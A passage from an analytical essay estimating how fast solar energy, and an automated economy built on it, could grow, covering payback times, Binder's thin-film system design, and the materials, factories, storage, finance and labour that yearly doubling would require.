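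Louwen and colleagues concluded that by about 2011 solar panels had produced as much energy in total as had been used to make them, earlier than Dale and Benson expected. Louwen and colleagues counted primary energy, whereas Dale and Benson focused on electricity. The date also depends on how well old panels performed, which few owners measured. Louwen and colleagues assumed that systems delivered 50 percent of their theoretical output in 1975, rising to 80 percent by 2015. If the figure stayed at 50 percent, and the other estimates were also off, the date could be as late as 2018. Ferroni and Hopkirk found that panels take far longer to produce the energy used to make them, but Louwen and colleagues say that their study greatly overstated that energy and understated the panels' output and lifetime.

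Solar panels now generate much more energy than the industry uses to make new ones. The fleet grew by 31 percent in 2025, which is a continuous rate of 0.27 per year. With an energy payback time of one year, that growth took the equivalent of about 27 percent of the fleet's output, or 2.4 percent of world electricity. Dale and Benson had forecast that solar might supply a tenth of world electricity by 2020, and that making new panels would use 9 percent of world electricity if the payback time did not improve, but less than 2 percent if it kept falling. Solar reached roughly a tenth of world electricity five years late, and the energy used to make panels is close to the lower forecast, partly because growth has slowed.

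Energy payback times measured today can therefore be a poor guide to future limits on growth. Louwen and colleagues mention an earlier calculation that monocrystalline solar could sustainably grow by around 7 percent a year. That figure was based on the assumption that the energy needed to make panels would stay fixed. Solar has since grown several times as fast while still generating at least as much energy as panel manufacturing uses.

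### Why a manufactured energy source is different

The limit 1/T sets how fast solar can expand, but not whether growth can continue indefinitely. *Climbing the Energy Ladder* (Lemoine, 2025) examines that question by adding energy to a standard economic growth model, so that labour, capital and energy produce output. Most of the analysis leaves out general technological progress to isolate the effect of energy.

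Lemoine finds that the outcome depends on how people get energy. Wood and crops come from a fixed area of land, so output per person falls as the population grows. Coal can keep output per person constant, because miners can dig more of it with more labour, machines and energy. But the number of workers limits how fast coal production can grow, so coal alone cannot make people steadily richer. An oil well takes a large initial investment and then flows largely by itself. Oil can also sustain output per person, unless each well yields too little energy to drill enough new ones.

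A solar panel also takes an initial investment and then produces energy for years, but factories can make panels from energy and machines. Lemoine shows that making panels this way can sustain growth in output per person in two cases. In the first, panel makers can replace labour and other inputs with more energy. In the second, robots make the panels, and robots and energy make the robots. In both cases, each unit of energy must also be productive enough at making more energy.

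The second case closely resembles the automated economy that Binder and Forethought describe. Without automation, a shortage of workers eventually slows panel production, however much energy is available. With automation, more panels power more robots, which build more panels, so the energy supply grows in proportion to its own size, as exponential growth requires. Robots alone would not be enough, because a fixed energy supply would eventually stop their numbers from growing.

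Lemoine does not estimate how fast such an economy would grow, and the model leaves out limits on space. Its results explain why solar power could keep expanding for a long time where wood, coal and oil could not, but do not show that it could double every year.

### An economy that runs on today's panels

Part 4 of Binder's series, published in June 2026, applies payback times to the whole economy. It uses the same input-output tables as the earlier parts to calculate how long each sector's capital must run to produce as much of the sector's output as it takes to replace that capital. The calculation covers the whole supply chain, so the figure for electricity includes the power used to make the steel in the machines that make solar panels. It assumes cheap robot labour, factories that run around the clock and no offices or other facilities for human workers.

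| Sector | Payback time with current energy supply | Payback time with everything electric and solar-powered |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.08 years | 1.57 years |
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.11 years | 0.01 years |
| Machine tools | 0.08 years | 0.08 years |
| Iron and steel | 0.05 years | 0.05 years |
| Computing | 0.03 years | 0.03 years |
| **Maximum growth rate of the whole economy** | **1.15 per year** | **0.48 per year** |

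The economy could double in about seven months with today's mix of energy sources, but it would take about 1.4 years if solar panels were the only source of electricity. In the solar-only case, the electricity sector alone limits growth to 1/1.57, or 0.64 per year, which is slightly too slow for yearly doubling. The whole economy would grow more slowly still, because it must also use electricity to make goods other than panels.

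The range of 1 to 2.6 years calculated above for European roofs gives some independent support for the figure of 1.57 years. However, Part 1 of the series gave a maximum growth rate of 0.61 for an economy powered by solar without storage, even though it assumed the economy still had offices and other facilities for people. The two calculations probably value the panels differently, so the rate of 0.48 could easily be wrong by a quarter.

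Energy is the tightest limit on growth in this calculation. Even if energy were free, the maximum growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, because sectors such as machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

### A solar system built for fast growth

Binder then estimates how quickly a solar-powered energy system could reproduce itself with known physics and some decades of engineering. The large savings come from using much less material. Making materials more efficiently would not help much, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy, and that ratio has barely changed for decades.

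Most of a modern panel's weight is there to make it last. In the systems that Stucki and colleagues analysed, the glass is 3.2 millimetres thick and weighs about 8 kilograms per square metre. Durability matters little in a fast-growing fleet, because most of the panels are new. At a continuous growth rate r, the average age of a panel is 1/r, or 1.4 years if the fleet doubles every year.

Binder's panel is a plastic film that weighs 100 grams per square metre and lasts one year. Robots would unroll it on the ground and staple it down. Two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly, turn sunlight into electricity. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The upper layer captures visible light, and the lower one the infrared light that passes through. Thin coatings of aluminium oxide keep out moisture.

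The film would convert 25 percent of sunlight into electricity under test conditions. At a sunny site, sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night. Dust, heat and wiring reduce the output by a fifth, so each square metre would deliver an average of 40 watts (200 × 0.25 × 0.8). Making a square metre of the film alone takes 4.1 megajoules, which it would generate in just over a day.

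Binder chooses iron-air batteries for night-time power. Charging turns iron ore into metallic iron, and discharging rusts the iron in air, which releases energy. Iron-air batteries return only about 55 percent of the electricity they take in, compared with 85 to 90 percent for lithium-ion batteries. But iron ore is almost free, and lithium-ion batteries need about ten times as much material per unit of energy stored.

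The next table gives the energy needed to build the system, including storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, for each watt it delivers on average.

| Component | Energy to build, megajoules per watt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 | 17% |
| Cables, converters and power line | 0.57 | 64% |
| Storage | 0.17 | 19% |
| Total | 0.90 | 100% |

One watt delivers 0.0864 megajoules a day, so the payback time is 10.4 days. Shortening the power line to 100 kilometres would reduce the payback time to under five days.

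Energy analysts often compare technologies by their energy return on investment, the energy a system produces over its lifetime divided by the energy used to build it. *Assessing the photovoltaic technology landscape* (Zhou and Carbajales-Dale, 2018), for example, uses it to compare types of solar panel. By that measure, Binder's film system is not much better than current ones. It returns its energy about 35 times in one year, compared with about 30 times in 30 years for a silicon system with a payback time of one year. But growth depends on how soon the energy comes back, so the film system is far better for expanding an economy quickly.

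### Counting the factories

The payback time of 10.4 days leaves out the energy used to build factories. Normally that energy is small per panel, because a factory makes panels for decades. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, the average factory is only a few weeks old and has made far fewer panels, so the energy per panel is much higher.

Binder measures this cost with a breakeven time for each type of plant, which is how long the plant must run before the energy used in its products equals the energy used to build it. A simple aluminium smelting cell, for example, takes 2.6 terajoules to build and makes metal worth 62 terajoules a year, so it breaks even in about 16 days. Spreading the cost over an average age of 1/r adds r × C to the payback time, where C combines the breakeven times of all 36 processes in the supply chain. The maximum growth rate then satisfies

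r × (10.4 + r × C) = 1

with time in days and C equal to 154. The solution is r = 0.054 per day, which means a doubling time of 13 days.

Delays in processing materials and building factories lengthen the doubling time to 16 days. Binder assumes that most materials take a day or two to process, and that robots build most factories in two to three weeks and the ones that run hottest in up to five weeks. Transport and waiting between stages would add more time, but if they added up to 12 days at each step, doubling would still take no more than about a month.

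### Weak points in the design

Perovskites are the most obvious risk. Laboratory cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28 percent efficiency, so 25 percent for a finished panel is ambitious but plausible. Durability is less certain, because moisture, heat and ultraviolet light damage perovskites. Nobody has mass-produced a film this thin and tested it stapled to the ground through a year of wind and hail.

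Shorter-lived film would still not prevent yearly doubling. If panels last L years, a growing fleet must also replace the ones that fail, and the share of output that goes into making panels becomes

share = r × T / (1 − e^(−rL))

If the energy payback time is 10.4 days and capacity doubles every year, building new and replacement systems takes 4 percent of the energy output when systems last one year and 12 percent when they last three months. This calculation assumes that the power lines and batteries are replaced along with the film, so it overstates the energy needed. Film that lasted three months would be even less of a problem at Binder's top speed, because the fleet would double more than five times before the first panels failed.

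The batteries depend on a catalyst made of iron, nitrogen and carbon, which helps them take in oxygen from the air. Researchers have shown that it works for hundreds of hours, but not for a full year (8,760 hours). Simpler catalysts would lower the battery's efficiency only slightly, to about 50 percent. An economy could also do without storage and run its factories only in daylight. In Binder's calculation, which assumes a 1,000-kilometre power line, that lengthens the doubling time from 16 to 23 days.

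Scarce elements are a more serious obstacle to large-scale use. A system that delivered 100 TW, more than five times the 18 TW that the world uses now, would contain 0.31 million tonnes of caesium and 9.1 million tonnes of iodine. Known reserves are at most 0.19 million tonnes of caesium and 6.3 million tonnes of iodine, enough for about 60 TW and 70 TW. Film that lasts one year would exhaust them sooner unless factories recovered both elements from old panels. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it would cost more, and Binder thinks perovskites without caesium should be possible. If solar capacity doubled every year, the world would have a little under two years to solve the problem after solar matched today's total energy use, or about a month if capacity doubled every 16 days.

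The estimates for factories are harder to check because nobody has built most of these plants. Binder used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help design the system, to work out the lightest plant for each process and to estimate how long each would take to build. Binder then compared the ten most important plants with the equipment that American industry uses now. Seven had breakeven times that were equal to those of current equipment or shorter, some as little as one-sixth as long. Two had longer breakeven times, and the one for transport was only one-nineteenth as long. Replacing the AI's estimates with the amount of capital that industry uses today raises the doubling time from 13 to 32 days, before delays.

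The construction times seem the least realistic part. Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days to build, and polysilicon plants have often taken two years. Binder's equation gives a doubling time of about a month if every plant in the supply chain takes 168 days, and nearly three months if every plant takes two years. So energy would not prevent yearly doubling even with two-year construction times, provided that the system itself needs as little material as Binder estimates.

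These calculations cover only the limits on how fast the energy supply can grow. Robots, vehicles and computer chips have longer supply chains than film and power lines, and Binder accepts that they could hold back the economy more than energy does. In that case, the energy system would grow only as fast as they did, even if it could double in 16 days.

### If the design fails

Doubling in weeks requires all of thin film, cheap storage and light factories, but doubling yearly requires much less. For film that lasts one year, the formula allows yearly doubling with a payback time of up to about 260 days, 25 times as long as Binder's estimate. A design between today's glass panels and Binder's film would probably be enough.

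If nothing better than today's panels proves practical, Binder's limit of 0.48 per year remains, because it does not depend on the new design. An all-solar economy could then double no faster than every 1.4 years. For the whole economy to double every year, the payback time would have to fall from 1.57 to about 0.9 years, as a rough interpolation between Binder's results for solar power and for free energy suggests. If the energy needed to make panels keeps falling by 12 to 13 percent with each doubling of installed capacity, that would take a little over four doublings, from 3 TW to more than 50 TW of peak power worldwide. Until then, yearly doubling would require a large supply of energy from other sources.

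## What yearly doubling would require of the solar industry

The world had about 3 TW of solar panels at the end of 2025, including about 0.7 TW installed that year, according to IEA PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets* (2026). Doubling that total in one year would take 3 TW of new panels, 4.3 times the 2025 additions. The next doubling would take 6 TW, and the one after that 12 TW.

The table compares this with two slower paths, one where annual additions double every year and one where they grow by 30 percent a year. Figures are in terawatts and leave out retirements. Year 1 is 2026, though none of the paths matches that year's additions, which will probably be about 0.6 TW.

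| Year | Fleet doubles: added | Fleet | Additions double: added | Fleet | Additions grow 30%: added | Fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 12 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 1.2 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 12 | 24 | 5.6 | 13 | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 24 | 48 | 11 | 24 | 2.0 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 48 | 96 | 22 | 46 | 2.6 | 11 |
| 6 | 96 | 192 | 45 | 91 | 3.4 | 15 |

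If annual additions double each year from today's level, the fleet grows by 47 percent in year 1, 64 percent in year 2 and 78 percent in year 3, and then gets closer to doubling each year. It reaches any given size about a year later than a fleet that doubles from the start, so the sudden jump to 3 TW in year 1 matters fairly little.

The solar industry expects much less than any of these paths. According to pv magazine, Wang Bohua of the China Photovoltaic Industry Association projected average additions of 725 to 870 GW a year for 2026 to 2030. Growth of 30 percent a year would give an average of about 1,650 GW a year.

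### Matching the world's energy use

The world uses electricity at an average rate of about 3.5 TW. At a capacity factor of 13 percent, producing that much would take 27 TW of panels. Total energy use is about 18 TW, which would take 138 TW of panels.

| Solar output matches | Fleet doubles | Additions double | Additions grow 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| World electricity use in 2025 | 3.2 years | 4.2 years | 8.3 years |
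| Total energy use | 5.5 years | 6.6 years | 14.5 years |

According to GreentechLead, solar generated 9 percent of the world's electricity in 2025, with output lagging behind installed capacity. Counting from that output, the first target is about 3.5 doublings away instead of 3.2.

The second target is probably too high, because electric motors and heat pumps use less energy than the engines and boilers they replace. Panels would also generate more electricity at sunnier sites. PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026) describes a scenario for 2050 in which 63.4 TW of panels generate 104,000 TWh a year, a capacity factor of 19 percent. With that capacity factor, a fleet that doubled every year would reach both targets about six months sooner.

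### Factories and money

Idle factories could cover about a sixth of the first doubling. Jäger-Waldau puts wafer capacity, the lowest among the four manufacturing stages, at 1,358 GW a year at the end of 2025, 480 GW more than the cells made that year. ITRPV's *International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaics* (2026), an annual survey of solar manufacturers and their suppliers, gives lower figures for both capacity and shipments, but a similar gap of 524 GW. Many of the idle lines are outdated, though buyers desperate for panels would probably pay enough to restart them.

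At full capacity, all existing factories could make about 1.3 TW of panels in year 1, less than half of what the doubling requires. They could make another 1.3 TW in year 2, but because they would have no idle capacity left, new factories would have to supply all of the increase from 3 to 6 TW. If additions grew by 30 percent a year instead, existing factories would be enough until year 3.

A complete production chain has recently cost about $200 million per gigawatt, so building the 1.7 TW of capacity missing in year 1 would cost $340 billion. The world spent about $80 billion on solar factories in 2023, its busiest year. The next two doublings would cost $600 billion and $1.2 trillion. Equipment makers are preparing for a far smaller market. In a study reported by the German news site Sonnenseite, the research institutes Fraunhofer ISE and ISC Konstanz expect annual spending on solar manufacturing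 equipment to rise from $16.6 billion in 2025 to $43.8 billion in 2035.

Installed systems cost much more than the factories. Jäger-Waldau reports $436 billion of investment in solar power in 2025, or about $0.63 per watt added. At that price, installing the 12 TW of year 3 would cost $7.5 trillion, which is 6.5 percent of today's world output and about a quarter of current world investment. An economy that was also doubling every year could afford this, but today's economy would have to give up a great deal of other investment.

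### Materials for the first three years

The next table converts the first three doublings of the fleet into inputs, using current amounts per watt.

| Input | Per GW of panels | Year 1 (3 TW) | Year 2 (6 TW) | Year 3 (12 TW) | World supply now, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | 2,100 t | 6.3 Mt | 12.6 Mt | 25 Mt | 3.7 Mt (capacity) |
| Silver | 10.3 t | 31,000 t | 62,000 t | 123,000 t | 32,500 t |
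| Copper | 4,000–5,000 t | 12–15 Mt | 24–30 Mt | 48–60 Mt | 23 Mt (mined) |
| Aluminium | 13,300–21,000 t | 40–63 Mt | 80–126 Mt | 160–252 Mt | 80 Mt |
| Glass | 43,000 t | 130 Mt | 260 Mt | 520 Mt | – |
| Land | 13 km² | 39,000 km² | 78,000 km² | 156,000 km² | – |

The polysilicon data come from Jäger-Waldau, and the data on silver per gigawatt come from ITRPV. Silver supply is mine output plus recycling, as given in the Silver Institute's *Silver Market in a Deficit for Fifth Straight Year* (2026).

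The copper figures are the roughest. Abdelbaky, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Primary and Secondary Material Flows for the Future Global Deployment*, project that solar will use 145 to 280 million tonnes of copper between 2025 and 2050, in scenarios that end with 29 to 75 TW of panels. That works out to 4 to 5 kilograms per kilowatt of panels added. Today's systems probably use more, because the projection assumes manufacturers will keep reducing the material they use.

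Rennie Advisory's *Aluminating the Path* (2026) estimates that solar used 8 million tonnes of aluminium in 2024, a tenth of world production. That is 13.3 kilograms per kilowatt added that year. But Rennie Advisory also assumes 21 kilograms per kilowatt for large solar farms and 37 for rooftops, which would imply a much larger total. Wood Mackenzie's *Harnessing the sun* puts the average system at 21 kilograms per kilowatt, so the table uses a range of 13.3 to 21.

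Polysilicon would run short first, since the first year would require 1.7 times the world's capacity. But quartz is plentiful, and Chinese producers have shown that polysilicon plants can expand quickly.

Among mined materials, silver would run short first. Solar would use about 95 percent of world supply in year 1 and nearly twice the supply in year 2. A lower estimate of solar's silver use in 2025, 186.6 million ounces, appears in pv magazine's *Silver demand from PV industry expected to drop 19% this year* (2026) and still implies three-quarters of world supply in year 1. Copper and aluminium would run short in year 2, when solar alone would use about as much as the world now produces, or more.

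Mines are slow to raise output. The average silver price rose by 42 percent in 2025 while mine output rose by 3 percent, partly because most silver is a by-product of mining lead, zinc, copper or gold. According to Abdelbaky and colleagues, copper mining capacity has also grown by about 3 percent a year. Recycling would hardly help, because the panels now reaching the end of their lives were made when the industry was a tiny fraction of its present size.

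Jäger-Waldau, citing numerous studies, concludes that materials would not prevent the installation of many terawatts of solar. That is compatible with these figures because the studies consider growth over decades. Making 21 TW of new panels over 25 years would take an average of about 8,700 tonnes of silver a year, only a fifth more than solar used in 2025. Making them in three years would use about a third of the world's known silver reserves in that time.

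### Copper for silver

Silver forms the thin lines on a cell that collect its current. At the June 2026 price, the silver in a panel cost about 2.5 cents per watt, more than a quarter of a finished panel's price, so manufacturers already have a strong reason to replace it.

They have mainly used less of it so far. ITRPV expects TOPCon cells, the dominant type, to go from 10 milligrams of silver per watt in 2025 to 6.3 milligrams by 2036. Such savings buy little time when production doubles every year. Halving the use of a material buys one year, and in general, cutting it to a fraction f of the old amount buys

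log₂(1/f) years.

For TOPCon cells f is 0.63, so a decade of planned savings would postpone the silver shortage by eight months.

Replacing silver entirely would remove the problem, and copper is the obvious candidate. The switch would add little to the copper in a solar installation, which already contains several hundred times as much copper as silver, mostly in its cables. But copper is hard to use in TOPCon cells because manufacturers fire the contacts at high temperatures, which oxidise copper and can make it spread into the silicon and damage it. Plating, which deposits the copper from a liquid, avoids firing, but ITRPV finds that it still has no significant share of mass production.

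Copper adoption is further along in heterojunction cells, which have thin layers of non-crystalline silicon on both sides of the wafer and are processed at much lower temperatures. Some manufacturers already use copper pastes or silver-coated copper for these cells. ITRPV projects that by 2036, contacts made partly of copper will have 62 percent of the heterojunction market and pure copper contacts another 30 percent. But heterojunction cells made up only about 5 percent of shipments in 2025.

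The cells best suited to copper also usually have a transparent coating that contains indium, which is scarcer than silver. Abdelbaky and colleagues cite an estimate of 50,000 tonnes for the world's indium resources, although it dates from 2009. They conclude that cells of this kind need a replacement for indium if the industry is to install terawatts a year, and the alternatives are still at an early stage.

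Markus Fischer, who co-chairs the ITRPV committee, told PV Tech he was confident that solar manufacturers would not run short of silver. This is plausible for a market of about 1 TW a year. At 6 or 12 TW a year, avoiding a shortage would require copper contacts in nearly all cells within two or three years, and nothing in the roadmap suggests a change that fast. A much higher silver price would speed up the switch to copper.

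### Frames, cables and glass

Removing the frame from every solar panel would postpone an aluminium shortage by only about six months. Frames accounted for 29 percent of solar's aluminium use in 2025, while mounting structures accounted for 66 percent. Abdelbaky and colleagues expect the switch to frameless panels to be slow, and project that frames will still account for 23 percent in 2050.

Steel could replace aluminium in frames and mounts, and the world makes over twenty times as much steel as aluminium. Suppliers now sell steel and glass-composite frames. pv magazine's *New materials in the frame* (2026) reports that American rules on domestic content and quality problems with thin aluminium frames have raised interest in them. Two years earlier, doubts about reliability had slowed such alternatives, according to pv magazine's *Aluminum frames lead solar panel costs amid shifting industry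 prices* (2024). Rennie Advisory, which wrote its study for the aluminium industry, expects aluminium to remain dominant.

Copper may be harder to avoid. Abdelbaky and colleagues think it could be the biggest bottleneck for solar even at ordinary growth rates. Cables contain about 75 percent of solar's copper and inverters 13 percent. Power companies have used aluminium cables as a substitute for decades, but these would add to the demand for aluminium.

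The standard panel described by Götz and colleagues produces 595 watts and has two sheets of glass, each 2 millimetres thick. That is about 43 grams of glass per watt, so year 1 would take 130 million tonnes, compared with roughly 31 million for all the panels shipped in 2025. The raw materials are common, and the limit would be how quickly companies could build furnaces. Thinner glass would help somewhat, but front sheets under 2 millimetres had only about 5 percent of the market for double-glass panels in 2025, and manufacturers worry about hail. The industry is moving towards more glass, as double-glass panels replace those with a plastic back.

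Thin-film panels do not use polysilicon, but they have only about 2 percent of the market and depend on rarer elements. Kavlak and McNerney (2015), in *Metals Production Requirements for Rapid Photovoltaics Deployment*, found that if thin-film panels supplied more than a small share of electricity, tellurium and indium production would have to grow faster than production of most metals ever has. Silicon production could stay within historical growth rates.

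Perovskites look better on this measure. *The Resource Demand of Terawatt-Scale Perovskite Tandem Photovoltaics* (2023) calculates that the cell layers in panels with two perovskite layers would weigh about 30,000 tonnes per terawatt, compared with 2.1 million tonnes of polysilicon today. ITRPV expects mass production of tandem panels, which stack two light-absorbing layers, to begin around 2027. Nearly all the first ones will combine perovskite with an ordinary silicon cell, so they will still need wafers. Tandems also need the same cables and mounts per square metre as other panels, unless manufacturers adopt something like Binder's short-lived film.

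### Land

Land would not be a problem in the first three years. At the panel size given by Götz and colleagues, a gigawatt of panels covers 4.3 square kilometres. If panels cover a third of the ground, with gaps to keep the rows from shading one another, a gigawatt takes 13 square kilometres. The 21 TW added in three years would occupy about 273,000 square kilometres, slightly less than Italy. Putting panels on rooftops would reduce the land needed, and about 40 percent of the panels installed in 2025 went into rooftop and other small systems.

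Five more doublings would bring the fleet to 768 TW by the end of year 8. It would then occupy about 10 million square kilometres, a little more than the Sahara, and produce over five times as much energy as the world uses today.

### Storage

A mostly solar supply needs batteries that can store about 13 hours of average demand. On a clear day with 12 hours of sun, a panel's output roughly follows half a sine wave. If the day's output exactly covers 24 hours of constant demand, output at noon is π (about 3.1) times demand. Output exceeds demand for nine and a half hours, and the surplus equals about 13 hours of demand, or 55 percent of the day's use. Battery losses slightly increase the storage needed. Batteries on this scale would cover the night but not a cloudy week or a northern winter, which would require extra panels, long power lines or other power plants.

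Jäger-Waldau reports that the world installed 247 to 315 gigawatt-hours of battery storage in 2025, over 50 percent more than in 2024. That is enough to store about three hours of average output from the panels added that year. If battery installations kept growing by 50 percent a year, this figure would reach 13 hours in under four years if annual solar additions stayed flat, or in nearly ten if they grew by 30 percent a year.

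The gap is far larger if the fleet doubles. The 3 TW of panels added in year 1 would produce 390 GW on average, and storing 13 hours of that output would take about 5 terawatt-hours of batteries, 16 to 20 times what the world installed in 2025. By year 3, the panels added would need 20 terawatt-hours, while battery installations growing 50 percent a year would supply only about 1 terawatt-hour. Relative to current output, batteries would be a tighter constraint than panels or silver. Manufacturers have some room to expand, since investment in battery factories has been outpacing the market and electric cars use many more batteries than power grids do.

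Storage would also roughly double the cost of solar power. Jäger-Waldau calculates that moving 30 percent of a solar plant's output to other hours adds $22 per megawatt-hour. Moving 55 percent would add about $40, slightly more than the $36 cost of electricity from a fixed installation without storage.

These batteries would not all be needed at once. After one doubling, solar would supply only about a fifth of today's electricity use, and other power plants could still cover the nights. Running factories only in daylight would also reduce the need for batteries, but would slow growth.

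## What held solar back, and what automation would change

The solar industry added 0.7 TW of panels in 2025. To double installed capacity in one year, it would have to add 3 TW. Whether it could grow that fast depends on what limited it in the past and whether the same limits would apply in an automated economy.

### Three readings of the record

Solar may have grown about as fast as large energy hardware can. The years since 2011 are poor evidence for this, because factories usually had capacity to spare. The shortage of 2004 to 2008 is better evidence, because buyers wanted more panels than the industry could make. The spot price of polysilicon rose to 17 times its 2003 level, everyone in the supply chain had a strong reason to expand, and production grew by 55 percent a year.

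Solar's growth can also be read as a floor on how fast energy build-out could go after advanced AI. Human workers built and ran the factories, and since 2011 manufacturers have rarely been sure of selling everything they could make. Even so, Chinese polysilicon capacity nearly doubled in each of 2022 and 2023. With free labour and certain demand, the industry might have grown much faster.

Finally, solar may be a poor comparison. Investment in solar power was $436 billion in 2025, about 0.4 percent of world output. Solar companies could buy glass, machines and labour from an economy hundreds of times larger, whereas an economy that copies itself has to make all of these. But solar also had to win customers from coal, gas and wind, which a whole economy does not have to do. Such an economy could therefore grow either faster or slower than solar did.

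### Buyers and finance

Solar installation can speed up quickly when buyers face a deadline. In 2025, Chinese developers rushed to connect plants before the guaranteed price ended on 1 June, and China added 45 GW in April, 93 GW in May and 14 GW in June (Patel, *Chart: Why China's solar boom is slowing down*, Carbon Brief, 2026). The May figure was nearly five times that of May 2024 (*In May 2025, domestic PV installations surged, reaching 92.92 GW*, SMM, 2025) and more than any other country installed in all of 2024 (*China Solar Additions Surge to Record in May Ahead of Deadline*, IENE, 2025).

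These are mostly AC figures, and 93 GW corresponds to roughly 120 GW of panels. At that monthly rate, China would install about 1.45 TW a year, twice the world total for 2025 but less than half of what a doubling would take. China could not have sustained this, because the world's factories were making only about 73 GW of panels a month. Manufacturers must have made many of the May panels earlier, and crews had probably mounted some of them before May.

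April to June as a whole is a fairer test. China installed almost half of its 2025 total in those three months, so its crews and grid companies could work about twice as fast as they did on average that year. They had too few orders to keep up that pace for the rest of the year.

Additions then fell sharply, although the factories and crews were still there. In April 2026 China added 10 GW, 79 percent less than a year earlier. David Fishman of the consultancy Lantau Group thinks the main difficulty is that developers and banks have not yet worked out how to finance projects without guaranteed revenue. In a LinkedIn post that Patel quotes, he called it a "major oversimplification" to blame falling demand for solar, as some reports had.

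Demand for solar is hard to separate from financing, because the owner pays nearly all of a plant's costs before it earns anything. Higher interest rates can therefore stop a project even when panels are cheap. In the United States, power from new large solar farms cost an average of $60 per megawatt-hour in 2024, up from $53, and PV Tech's *US utility PV up 56% in 2024* lists higher financing costs among the reasons.

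In Pakistan, households and businesses created a solar boom without a national plan. Grid electricity prices rose by about 155 percent between 2021 and 2024, while the price of imported panels fell to about 8 cents per watt by 2025. *Pakistan's Solar Surge* (Bazilian and Chattopadhyay, 2026) puts the cost of rooftop solar power at roughly 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, when many customers were paying 10 to 18 cents for grid power. Pakistan imported 17 GW of panels in 2024, twice as much as in 2023.

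IEA PVPS estimates that Pakistan had 52.2 GW of solar capacity at the end of 2025, including 15.8 GW added that year. If all the panels imported in 2024 were installed that year, capacity grew by nearly 90 percent in 2024 and by 43 percent in 2025. Pakistan therefore nearly doubled its capacity once, with very strong demand and a glut of foreign panels. Its 2024 imports were only about 2 percent of the modules made worldwide that year, so the boom did not strain module factories.

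### Permits and grid connections

Developers in the United States had 956 GW of solar projects waiting for grid connections at the end of 2024, according to Berkeley Lab's *Utility-Scale Solar* (2025). The queue had shrunk by 12 percent in a year, but building every project in it would still take over twenty years at the 2025 rate of installation. Developers often apply for more sites than they intend to use, so the queue overstates how much solar they would build if they could connect it. But a company that wanted to build quickly would still have to wait behind the other applicants.

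Many Pakistani owners avoided the queue by installing solar without applying to the grid company. Only 5.3 GW of rooftop systems had official meters for selling power back by April 2025. Bazilian and Chattopadhyay cite estimates of another 19 GW without such meters and 8.3 GW with no grid connection at all. Together these exceed the highest demand the national grid met in the 2024 financial year.

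This gives a rough idea of what happens when permits no longer limit installation. Installation sped up, but power flowing back from rooftops overloaded local lines and burned out transformers. Owners of metered systems also paid less towards the grid, and the government estimated that by December 2024 they had shifted $563 million of costs onto other customers. In February 2026 the regulator cut what these owners earn for surplus power.

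A robot factory with its own solar farm could avoid most of these problems, since it wouldn't need permission to sell power or a long transmission line to distant customers. That is one attraction of the special economic zones in *AI 2027*. The factory would still need batteries or have to stop at night.

### Workers

Labour makes up around 22 percent of the cost of a panel made in the United States, according to pv magazine's *China dominated global solar job market in 2021* (2022). Job counts give a similar share. Evwind cites a US Department of Energy estimate that the full production chain for silicon panels employs 1,085 to 2,020 people per gigawatt of annual capacity. At $40,000 a year each, their wages come to 4 to 8 cents per watt, or 11 to 21 percent of the American module price in October 2026. Free labour would make American panels noticeably cheaper, but they would still cost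 far more than panels in Europe do now.

Installation is harder to automate because it happens outdoors, on uneven ground, and involves many different tasks. The best-known trial is at Bellefield in southern California, where robots from Maximo, owned by the American power producer AES, have installed 100 megawatts of panels. The robots lift panels into position and fasten them. Four worked beside human crews, and each robot placed more than one panel a minute. The crews installed up to 24 panels per person per hour, nearly double the usual rate in the region, according to Future Timeline's *Robots double the speed of solar farm construction* (2026). These figures imply two or three people for every robot.

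The robots only place panels. People still have to survey the site, drive in the posts, lay the cables and connect the inverters. Placement is a small part of the cost. A worker who places 12 panels of 595 watts an hour installs about 7 kilowatts. If the worker costs $40 an hour, including overheads, placement costs roughly half a cent per watt, and doubling the speed saves about a quarter of a cent. The average solar installation costs about 63 cents per watt.

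The number of robots could easily grow enough to save labour on a large scale, though. A robot that places 60 panels an hour for 2,000 hours a year installs about 71 megawatts. Placing 3 TW in a year would take around 42,000 such robots working one shift, or about 10,000 running almost continuously. The world already makes over half a million robotic arms a year.

Worker shortages have probably slowed solar only a little so far. Writing about the Bellefield project on its website, Amazon says 90 percent of American solar firms have had trouble finding qualified workers. But Pakistan kept installing solar despite having few certified installers. It had certified only 689 by early 2025 and recorded more than 143,000 installations in the preceding eight months, over 200 for each certified installer. Uncertified people must have done much of the work, and some of their systems may fail early.

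Labour has not yet limited solar's growth, but it would almost immediately if solar doubled every year, and cheap robots would remove that limit. IRENA estimated that solar employed 4.3 million people in 2021, including in manufacturing, sales and maintenance. The world installed about 175 GW that year, so there were nearly 25,000 jobs per gigawatt. At the same ratio, installing 3 TW a year would take 74 million people. Productivity has probably risen a lot since 2021, but even if it has doubled, the industry would need 37 million workers in the first year and twice as many in the second.

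### American aircraft, 1939 to 1944

Aircraft production in the Second World War shows how output of a complex product responds when one buyer will take everything and pay for the factories. *AI 2027* relies on the same period for its claim that superintelligent managers could convert industry quickly. The figures below come from the Aircraft Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945* (1945). Weight excludes engines and includes spare parts.

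| Year | Military aircraft | Growth | Airframe weight, million pounds | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,141 | | – | |
| 1940 | 6,086 | 184% | 24.6 | |
| 1941 | 19,290 | 217% | 85.7 | 248% |
| 1942 | 47,873 | 148% | 292.6 | 241% |
| 1943 | 85,946 | 80% | 742.9 | 154% |
| 1944 | 96,369 | 12% | 1,110.7 | 50% |

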